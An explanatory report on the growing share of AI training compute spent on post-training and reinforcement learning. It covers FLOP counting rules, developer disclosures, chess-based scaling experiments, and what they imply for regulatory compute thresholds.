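# The share of AI compute spent after pretraining, and what it means for compute-based regulation

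## What compute is spent on, and how it is counted

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and the largest language models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In the early 2020s, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Developers now put a growing amount into later stages, especially reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards what scored well. This change matters to lawmakers because several laws apply to a model only once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP. Estimates of the size of the change depend a good deal on who is counting and what unit they use.

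### The stages of a model's life

Pretraining starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. The network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, while the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is a poor assistant. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a study of 1-billion-parameter models, used eight worked examples in each prompt because base models could not consistently follow question-and-answer instructions.

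Many developers then continue the same kind of training on smaller and more selective data, such as code, mathematics or a single language. They call this continued pretraining or mid-training. It is hard to classify as part of pretraining or as a later stage, since each token takes exactly as much compute as a pretraining token, and a developer can count it either way.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies demonstrations, typically questions with good answers, and the model learns to predict them. In RL, the model instead writes its own attempts, and a program, a second model or human judges score them. The program runs tests on the code or checks the final answer. Everything after pretraining, mainly supervised fine-tuning and RL, is called post-training.

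Synthetic data generation does not train anything by itself. An existing model writes text, and a developer trains a model on it at whichever stage suits. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the best-known case, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that it uses compute in three places: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models.)

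The last stage is deployment, when users send requests and the model answers them. Running a trained model is called inference. One request takes very little compute, but hundreds of millions of users send so many that the total can eventually exceed all the compute the developer used for training, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so much inference

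Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use existing text, while a reinforcement learning (RL) run has to generate its own. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes the process. The current model generates several attempts, or rollouts, at each task in a batch, a reward function scores them, and the trainer updates the model's weights. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. Generating rollouts is inference, and it runs on the same software that serves users. Because each update changes the model, earlier rollouts reflect the behavior of an older version, so the system has to keep generating new ones.

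The model learns nothing from a lot of that generation. In the standard open-source method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the trainer compares each rollout with the average score in its group, usually 8 or 16 rollouts on the same task. If they all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group, but generating it still uses compute. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports a run training the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks in which, for an average of 55% of the problems, every rollout in the group succeeded. In another run in the paper, the generators started more rollouts than the trainer needed so that it wouldn't have to wait for the slowest, and the system discarded 60% of the rollouts.

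Generation takes more time than any other part of RL. Gholipour and colleagues timed it at 49% of each training step on ordinary workloads and 58% on ones with longer reasoning, and they cite other measurements ranging from roughly 70% to over 90%. Generation's share of FLOP can be quite different from its share of time.

### The counting rules

To process one token, a language model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP per token. Inference requires only this computation, which is called a forward pass.

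Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. For each layer, it computes the gradient of the layer's weights and the error signal passed back to the previous layer. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these calculations takes about as much compute as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N, and a training token takes 6N in total, three times as much as a token served to a user.

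N counts only active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, so N is 22 billion.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2N FLOPs for the inference engine to generate each rollout token and 6N for the training engine to process it again, forwards and backwards, for a total of 8N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and adds another 2N where a reference model also has to read each rollout, bringing the total to 10N.

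The 8N rule, which puts generation at a quarter of RL's FLOP, assumes that the trainer uses every token the generator produces. In practice, the trainer often doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model in which the trainer dropped every group whose scores were all the same, and generation took 89% of the FLOP. At 2N FLOP per token for generation and 6N for training, the generator processed about 24 tokens, counting both text it read and text it wrote, for each one the trainer processed.

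All these rules are approximations. They leave out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text, so they somewhat undercount the compute used in long rollouts.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 20 trillion tokens, then runs RL, generating 2 trillion rollout tokens and training on all of them. After release, the model processes 100 trillion tokens for users.

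| Use of compute | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 trillion | 6N | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| RL | 2 trillion | 8N | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Serving users | 100 trillion | 2N | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Training takes 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which RL is 12%. That 12% is the post-training share, meaning post-training compute divided by all the compute that trained the released model. Including the compute used to serve users raises the share spent after pretraining to 64%, but this is not a post-training share because serving users does not train the model.

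Even the 12% share depends on assumptions about how the RL is run. Adding a reference model would raise it to 14%. If the developer instead generated five tokens for each one it trained on, or 10 trillion in all, RL compute would double to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the share would rise to 21%, with the same amount of training data. More RL compute also doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, runs with 5 and 64 rollouts per problem typically ended at similar accuracy, although 64 rollouts use far more FLOP per step.

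The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the main industry guidance, has no rule on whether to count discarded rollouts. It tells developers to leave out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the ground that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reasoning could be extended to discarded rollouts, but one could object that the developer found the useful rollouts by throwing out the useless ones. Without a rule, I don't expect two companies to make the same choice.

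Synthetic data can change the figures just as much. Suppose a larger teacher model, with a trillion active parameters, writes one trillion tokens for the invented model to train on. Running the teacher takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the whole RL stage. Training the invented model on that text takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a count that covers only this training omits the larger of the two amounts.

### Share of what?

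People also quote shares of different totals. The narrowest is the final training run, which produced the released model. A wider total is all R&D compute, which adds trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined. The widest total is all the compute a company uses, including what it uses to serve users.

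If the hypothetical developer spent another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on research outside the final run, the same RL stage would be 12% of the final training run, 2.5% of research compute and 1.9% of company compute. RL's total share of research compute would be higher than 2.5%, because many of the experiments outside the final run would also be RL experiments.

A small project shows how much RL's share of compute depends on what the total includes. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for its main RL stage, against 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. That makes RL 84% of the listed training time, but the total excludes the compute used to pretrain the existing models that the project adapted. Including failed attempts raises the RL figure to 2,472 GPU-hours, though those attempts count as research compute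 rather than part of the final training run.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure because a chip usually does less arithmetic in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining. A model generates its rollouts one token at a time, and the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory. Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate tokens, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, and much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips that finish early may wait for the slowest.

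Chen and colleagues used 192 chips to generate rollouts and 64 to train on them, so three quarters of the chips were doing work that makes up a quarter of the arithmetic under the 8N rule. Even so, the training chips were idle 30% of the time and performed 10.5% of the arithmetic they theoretically could.

In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At 25% and 10% on the Nvidia H800, the chip they use as their standard, the invented model's pretraining would need about 13.5 million GPU-hours and its RL about 4.5 million. RL would then be 25% of the training measured in GPU-hours, compared with 12% measured in operations. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%. At 3%, RL would take just over half of the GPU-hours.

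Estimates of training compute can also be too high. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, an EU research report, lists two ways to estimate training compute: from parameters, as above, or from hardware. The hardware method multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Epoch AI suggests 0.3 as the fraction for large language models. For an RL run that achieved only 0.1, using 0.3 would overstate the FLOP threefold.

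Chips work faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than in 16, and developers commonly generate rollouts in 8-bit formats while training in 16-bit. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports that RL in 8-bit and 4-bit formats shortened rollout time and produced reward curves that closely overlapped those of 16-bit training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation the same, whatever its format. Under that rule, switching rollouts to 8 bits saves time and money but doesn't change their FLOP count.

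If every chip costs the same per hour, a stage's share of spending matches its share of GPU-hours. The two shares differ when a developer uses cheaper chips for one stage, or pays for sandboxes to run the model's code during RL. These sandboxes add nothing to the model's FLOP count.

### Why regulators chose compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. One practical advantage is that a regulator can ask for precautions before a model exists, because the 6N rule needs only the model's size and the amount of data, and a developer plans both before pretraining begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that compute is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider could verify it without seeing the model's design,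 and that a threshold spares small firms, which cannot afford that much compute. A threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a less capable model.

That last point assumes that compute tracks capability, and there is good evidence that it did when regulators were choosing their thresholds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain that would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The link was much weaker below the frontier, and across all 809 models compute explained 32% of the variation. Two models from the same company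 could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance.

Heim and Koessler claimed only that compute is roughly related to risk. Compute predicts a model's error in predicting text, that error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They wanted the threshold to be an initial filter that identifies models for closer examination.

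Both works focus on pretraining compute, however. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times parameters times training tokens, with no separate term for rollouts. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended this even though they accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

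RL also weakens the practical argument a little. A developer knows the size of a pretraining dataset in advance, but the length of rollouts changes as the model learns. In the GLM-5 run by Chen and colleagues, the average response tripled in length and tool calls rose from 20 to 51. A developer can still set an RL budget beforehand and stop when it runs out, but it cannot calculate the FLOP from the number of tasks.

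## What developers have disclosed about post-training compute

Developers seldom report the FLOP used in each stage of training. They have instead described their post-training compute with a chart, a rental bill, a number of days and a ratio to pretraining. Converted into post-training shares, the published figures range from 0.2% for a December 2024 model to as much as 85% for a May 2026 model. That range exaggerates the change, because the highest figures come from a company that started from another developer's base model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that pretrains its own models, went from 0.2% to about 4–9%, possibly higher, in a year.

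### Figures from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, along with a chart showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rises with the compute spent on RL. Lambert (2026) still used that chart in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University. The chart is evidence that more RL helped, but its compute axis has no numbers, so nobody can use it to calculate RL's share of the compute.

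DeepSeek disclosed more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which was 0.2% of the total. However, part of that post-training was distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. The 5,000 hours exclude the RL that produced R1, even though DeepSeek-V3 got some of the benefit of that RL.

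MiniMax, another Chinese company, published the price of an RL run in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. In its announcement, MiniMax said this was a tenth of what it had expected to pay. It credited its algorithm and the model's unusual attention design, which needs about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. A developer can therefore do a lot of RL and still spend a low share of its compute on it.

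xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much larger claim a month later. The launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, using more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the comparison as one with the RL for Grok 3, the previous model. If "pretraining scale" means that RL took as many FLOP as pretraining, the share was about 50%. The phrase could also just mean that xAI ran RL on a cluster as large as the ones it uses for pretraining.

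The tenfold increase alone doesn't determine RL's share of Grok 4's training compute, which also depends on how much RL compute Grok 3 used. Suppose both models used the same amount of pretraining compute. If Grok 3's RL took 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would make RL 9% of Grok 4's training compute. If it took 10% as much, RL's share would be 50%.

In the *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper, published in December 2025, DeepSeek gave its post-training budget as "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". Later in the paper, it gave the same figure for RL alone. DeepSeek argued that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little compute on post-training. It also reported that performance had kept improving as it increased the RL budget, and expected more compute to bring further gains.

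The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and code, reported elapsed time instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days. The institute put the cost of training at $2.75 million, at $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, which is 1.375 million GPU-hours, most of them for pretraining. A cluster of 1,024 chips would take 56 days to supply those hours, so post-training would account for 16% of the total if it kept every chip busy for nine days. The institute ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, so the 16% would include experiments as well as the final training run.

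### What followed in 2026

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor since renamed Grok Build, trains existing base models to write software. It released Composer 1.5 in February 2026. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reported that Cursor had scaled RL 20-fold over Composer 1 and had used more compute for post-training than went into the base model's pretraining, which would put post-training's share above 50%. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, confirms the 20-fold increase but doesn't mention the comparison with pretraining.

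If both claims are right, and almost all of the post-training was RL, then the RL for Composer 1 took more than 5% as much compute as pretraining. Nobody outside the company could check this when Composer 1 came out, because Cursor wouldn't identify the base model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a Cursor researcher who was asked directly whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model and replied that the company's main focus was RL.

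Cursor disclosed that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On its *Composer* product page, Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The total includes Moonshot's work, since a chart on the page divides the compute between Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot. But Cursor describes continued pretraining as well as RL in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, and the 85% appears to cover both. The post-training share could be well below 85% if continued pretraining took much of Cursor's compute.

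*DaisyRose-27B* (2026), from the AI infrastructure company RadixArk, describes a much smaller project of the same kind. The company ran RL on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for 18 days on 144 H200 chips, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. At 10% of the chips' peak speed, that is 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. If Alibaba pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, pretraining took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and RadixArk's RL was less than 0.5% of the total.

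Other companies have described how they use RL compute without giving a share. Lambert's talk includes data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models' reasoning added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. Monitoring doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer could reasonably leave it out of training compute, even when it is necessary for running RL safely.

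The disclosures in date order are as follows.

| Date | Model and source | Wording | Unit | Denominator | Implied post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI's o1, in Lambert | Chart against "train-time compute" | None | None | Unknown |
| Dec 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | "5K GPU hours for post-training" | GPU-hours | All V3 training, without R1 | 0.2% |
| June 2025 | *MiniMax-M1* | "within 3 weeks using 512 H800 GPUs" | Chips and time | None | About 2% for RL, on the assumptions below |
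| July 2025 | Grok 4, from xAI | "at pretraining scale" | None | Pretraining | About 50% if literal |
| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost" | Cost | Pretraining | Over 9% if cost means FLOP |
| Dec 2025 | *Olmo 3*, 32B | "~9 days (SFT, DPO, and RL)" | Elapsed time | None | Under 50%; at most 16% on 1,024 chips |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5, in Digital Applied | Second-hand: more than pretraining | Compute | Base model's pretraining | Over 50% |
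| May 2026 | Composer 2.5, from Cursor | "additional training and RL" | Compute | Moonshot's and Cursor's training | At most 85% |
| Nov 2026 | DaisyRose-27B, from RadixArk | "18 days on 144 H200 GPUs" | Chips and time | None | Under 0.5%, on a guess at pretraining |

### Converting DeepSeek's ratio

DeepSeek's ratio compares post-training compute with pretraining compute, not with the total. If post-training used exactly 10% as much compute as pretraining, its share of the total would be 0.10 divided by 1.10, or 9.1%. DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10%, so its share would be somewhat higher.

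This assumes that "cost" means FLOP. DeepSeek had earlier reported its costs in GPU-hours and dollars, so it probably meant one of those. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that chips reach 25% of their peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL. A GPU-hour of post-training would then do 0.4 times as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining. Post-training would take 0.04 times the FLOP of pretraining, and the share would fall to 3.8%.

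The 9.1% figure also depends on what DeepSeek counted as pretraining. Before post-training, DeepSeek trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that uses less compute. That is 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. If the "pre-training cost" covers only the original 14.8 trillion, adding the later tokens to the total lowers post-training's share from 9.1% to 8.6%.

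DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and several other domains, each with large-scale RL, and then used their outputs to train the final model. It also built synthetic tasks for RL and kept only those the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. It's unclear whether the stated post-training budget, 10% of pretraining compute, includes all this work. If the budget leaves out work that used as much compute again, post-training's share of the total would be 17% instead of 9.1%.

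### Converting MiniMax's rental bill

MiniMax gave the number of chips and the length of the run, so the calculation starts from hardware.

1. 512 chips working for 21 days is 258,000 GPU-hours. At $534,700, each hour cost $2.07, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for the same chip.
2. An H800 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 10% of that speed, the run took 9.2 × 10²² FLOP. The range of 5–20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL gives 4.6 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³.
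3. Before RL, MiniMax trained its existing base model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion active parameters, the 6N rule gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
4. RL was therefore 4.3% of the compute for these two stages, with a range of 2–8%.

The third step is a rough approximation. Shen and colleagues justify the 6N rule for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token and whose computation is mostly ordinary matrix multiplication. But MiniMax-M1 activates a tenth of its parameters per token and uses a different form of attention. The calculation also omits supervised fine-tuning.

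More importantly, it omits the original pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01. If that took 10 trillion tokens, the total rises to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and RL's share falls to 1.9%. Counting the 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining as post-training would raise the post-training share to 44%. A law that used this share would therefore have to define where pretraining ends.

### How far the figures can be trusted

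The two DeepSeek papers offer the best comparison because they come from one company and cover closely related models. Ten percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times the 5,000 hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training. Some of this increase may come from a change in what the company counted, since the first figure excluded R1's RL and the second may include the specialists' RL. But DeepSeek would have had to leave a great deal of compute out of its 2024 figure for this to explain the whole increase.

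The other disclosures are harder to compare, partly because companies publish what suits them. MiniMax was advertising how little its RL cost, while xAI and Cursor were promoting how much RL they had done. Developers that spend a typical share of their compute on post-training have less reason to mention it, so the published figures may well over-represent very low and very high shares.

Cursor's high share also depends on how it obtained its base model, since a company that builds on an open model can put its entire budget into later training. Leaving out the base model's pretraining, as the CantoneseLLM count did, would put DaisyRose-27B's share at 100%, although its RL was probably less than half a percent of all the compute behind the model. Cursor avoided this distortion by counting the base model's compute for Composer 2.5. The 85% therefore accurately describes how that model was made,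 but it's weak evidence about companies that do their own pretraining. Cursor is itself training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

Distillation, by contrast, lowers the reported figures for post-training compute, and developers are using it more. According to Lambert, the typical recipe in 2025 centred on one large RL run, but in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models among those trained this way. If a developer reports only the final model's training compute, the figure omits the specialists' RL, much as DeepSeek-V3's figure omitted R1's, though the specialists are now a planned part of the same project.

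The available figures therefore support a large rise in post-training compute since 2024, but they don't establish its current share at the leading American labs. Published totals don't establish that share either. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, covered in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, is about total compute. For GPT-5, the public has relied on outsiders such as Epoch AI, whose *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concluded that OpenAI had probably reduced total compute while relying more on post-training.

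### Whether open research groups can still afford it

Most of what the public knows in detail about training comes from groups that publish their methods. Lambert thinks these groups are losing the ability to do complete frontier post-training, the whole sequence of stages that turns a base model into a frontier product. In the Cornell talk, Lambert compared this with pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources it required were putting it out of reach. Lambert thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

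Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) says that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of frontier progress in 18 months. It also lists scaling laws for RL among the questions that published research has neglected. Lambert runs Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for post-training research, and so has an interest in persuading funders. The claim about neglected research is still plausible, because groups that can't afford large RL runs can't measure how the benefits of RL grow with compute. Regulators would then have to rely on what companies tell them.

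Developers also face obstacles besides compute. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the work on Snowball, an open model that the non-profit Open Athena pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. The team found that open-source RL software was immature and that very little good RL data was publicly available. It made more than 100 post-trained versions, 14 of which form the released model's lineage. By the team's own tests, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size.

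Snowball also shows how hard it can be to identify the final training run. Its lineage includes merging, in which developers combine the weights of several trained models, so more than one run contributed to the released weights. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance would exclude the discarded versions, but readers can count them too when a project publishes its whole history.

RadixArk's project is weak evidence against Lambert's worry, because the company paid for only one more stage of post-training on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using 1,200 tasks. That stage took 62,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $124,000 at $2 an hour. It raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of long tasks on a computer's command line, from 5.6% to 12.0%. Alibaba had presumably done most of the post-training, since Qwen3.8-27B already scored 73.0% on an earlier version of the test. The complete process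 would have cost RadixArk far more.

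## Experiments on dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The disclosures show how developers divided their compute, which isn't necessarily the division that would have produced the best model. Researchers have tried to find the best division by experiment. With a fixed budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less compute for RL, and the best split lies between the extremes. If the best RL share rises with the budget, the post-training share should keep growing as budgets grow. The most direct evidence comes from small chess-playing models, for which the best RL share did rise with the budget. It is much less clear what happens at frontier budgets, which are more than 10,000 times larger.

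### The chess experiments

Shen and colleagues chose chess because they needed to repeat both stages of training dozens of times, which would cost far too much with large language models. A small model can play chess reasonably well, and a program can check its moves exactly. Their models have the same design as ordinary language models but read and write moves instead of words, with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

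The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models attempted puzzles that each have a single correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 otherwise.

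For the main experiment, the team pretrained models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters for several different lengths, then ran RL on the pretrained models for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, so the team could look up which one produced the best model for any total compute budget.

At low budgets, the best split was nearly all pretraining, because RL improved a weak model too little to make up for its poor start. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best split moved towards RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute rose from 5% to 32%.

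Those figures are for pass@1, the fraction of puzzles a model solves on the first attempt. The team also measured pass@16, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. On that measure, RL helped the larger models little and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer that can check many answers and keep the best one might therefore want less RL than a developer whose users see only one answer.

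### The joint scaling law

To estimate the results of splits it hadn't tried, the team fitted a formula to the 36 runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the reward after RL, measured as pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts games it has not seen.
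- C_RL is the compute spent on RL, in FLOP.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP.
- f(L) is the reward that a model with loss L would reach after C_ref of RL.
- g(N, T) is the extra reward from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The loss is L = E + h/N^0.40 + k/T^0.68, where h and k are fitted constants and E = 0.412 is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The level is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L), so it rises as the loss falls. The slope is g = p + q log₁₀ T + r log₁₀ N, where p, q and r are fitted constants and q is about twice r.

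A lower pretraining loss raises the reward at any given amount of RL, and more pretraining data increases the reward gained from each further tenfold increase in RL. Because cutting pretraining makes the remaining RL less productive, the best split always includes some pretraining.

For each of 260 compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, the team used the formula to score about 400 ways of splitting the budget. The best model size increases with the budget. The optimal RL share is about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best size, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does. The fitted loss formula implies that the second budget is roughly 70 times the first, so the share rises by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

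These optima are loose, because at any given budget a range of RL shares gives almost the same reward, although that range moves upwards as the budget grows. The shares are also measured in FLOP, and RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. At the chip speeds assumed in the earlier worked example, a 28% share of the FLOP would take 49% of the GPU-hours. A developer that wanted the best model per dollar would therefore choose less RL than the formula gives.

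### Why the law can't be extended to frontier budgets

The splits the law gives can't be trusted at budgets another five orders of magnitude larger, because the rewards it predicts there are impossible. Continuing the trend of 4 points per order of magnitude to those budgets would bring the best RL share to about half, close to what xAI appeared to claim for Grok 4.

The loss can't fall below 0.412, so f(L) can't exceed about 0.68. Any further reward has to come from the RL term, which has no upper limit. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 0.08 (an invented figure), the predicted reward would rise from 0.68 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 1 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.16 at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the reward is the share of puzzles solved and can't exceed 1. Larger models make the problem worse, because g also rises with N and T. Capping the predicted reward at 1 wouldn't show which split is best, because many different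 splits would reach the cap.

The flaw arises because Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the middle of a curve they expect to be S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They chose a straight line because most of their RL runs ended before the levelling-off, and they warned readers not to take it as evidence of unlimited improvement. Only the 20-million-parameter runs went on long enough to estimate a ceiling. The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Finding the ceiling for a larger model would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

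The law is also less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it. When the team left out all the runs at one of the three smaller sizes and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was under 2 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when the team left out the 680-million-parameter runs, even though that model is only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the 680-million-parameter model.

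The team repeated part of the study with text. It pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematics, took 14 versions trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on each. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and more pretraining data again made the scores rise faster. This is good evidence that the relationships underlying the law aren't specific to chess. It is weaker evidence about the best split of compute, because the team used only one model size and didn't calculate an optimal RL share.

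### A theoretical model in which the share rises and then falls

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, reached a different answer using single-layer networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, rather than a language model. They divided the budget between pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. Pretraining took the largest share, and the best RL share first rose and then fell as the budget grew.

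In one model of how to divide compute between supervised fine-tuning and RL, fine-tuning gives feedback on every step, while RL gives a reward only when a whole sequence of steps is correct. An untrained AI model almost never gets a whole sequence right, so RL alone makes no progress for a long time. Doing some fine-tuning first avoids this delay. More fine-tuning also raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so a developer with a lot of compute benefits from using more of it on fine-tuning. When the demonstrations contain more errors, the best split shifts back towards RL.

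Shen and colleagues couldn't have found this pattern, because they used the same supervised fine-tuning recipe throughout and varied only how compute was split between pretraining and RL. But the theoretical model leaves out a lot. It freezes what the network learned in pretraining and treats good demonstrations as free, when in practice they are scarce and expensive. The chess result is better evidence about real training. The theory is a reason to doubt that the share must keep rising, and a reason to look at RL and supervised fine-tuning separately, since the post-training share includes both.

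### Starting RL during pretraining

Some researchers have questioned whether RL should wait until pretraining is over. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* describes applying RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining, which totaled 50 billion tokens. When applied after 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. When applied after 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

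This is compatible with the chess result that early RL is a poor use of compute, because the two studies measured different things. *Excursions* ran every RL job until it stopped improving, without holding total compute fixed. RL can work early and still help less than spending the same extra compute on pretraining. The early runs were also unreliable, and some failed to improve at all between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens.

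On harder competition problems, RL on the unfinished models was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, while quadrupling the model's size barely changed it. How much RL compute helps therefore depends partly on what the pretraining data contained, and a scaling law based only on the amount of data would not account for this.

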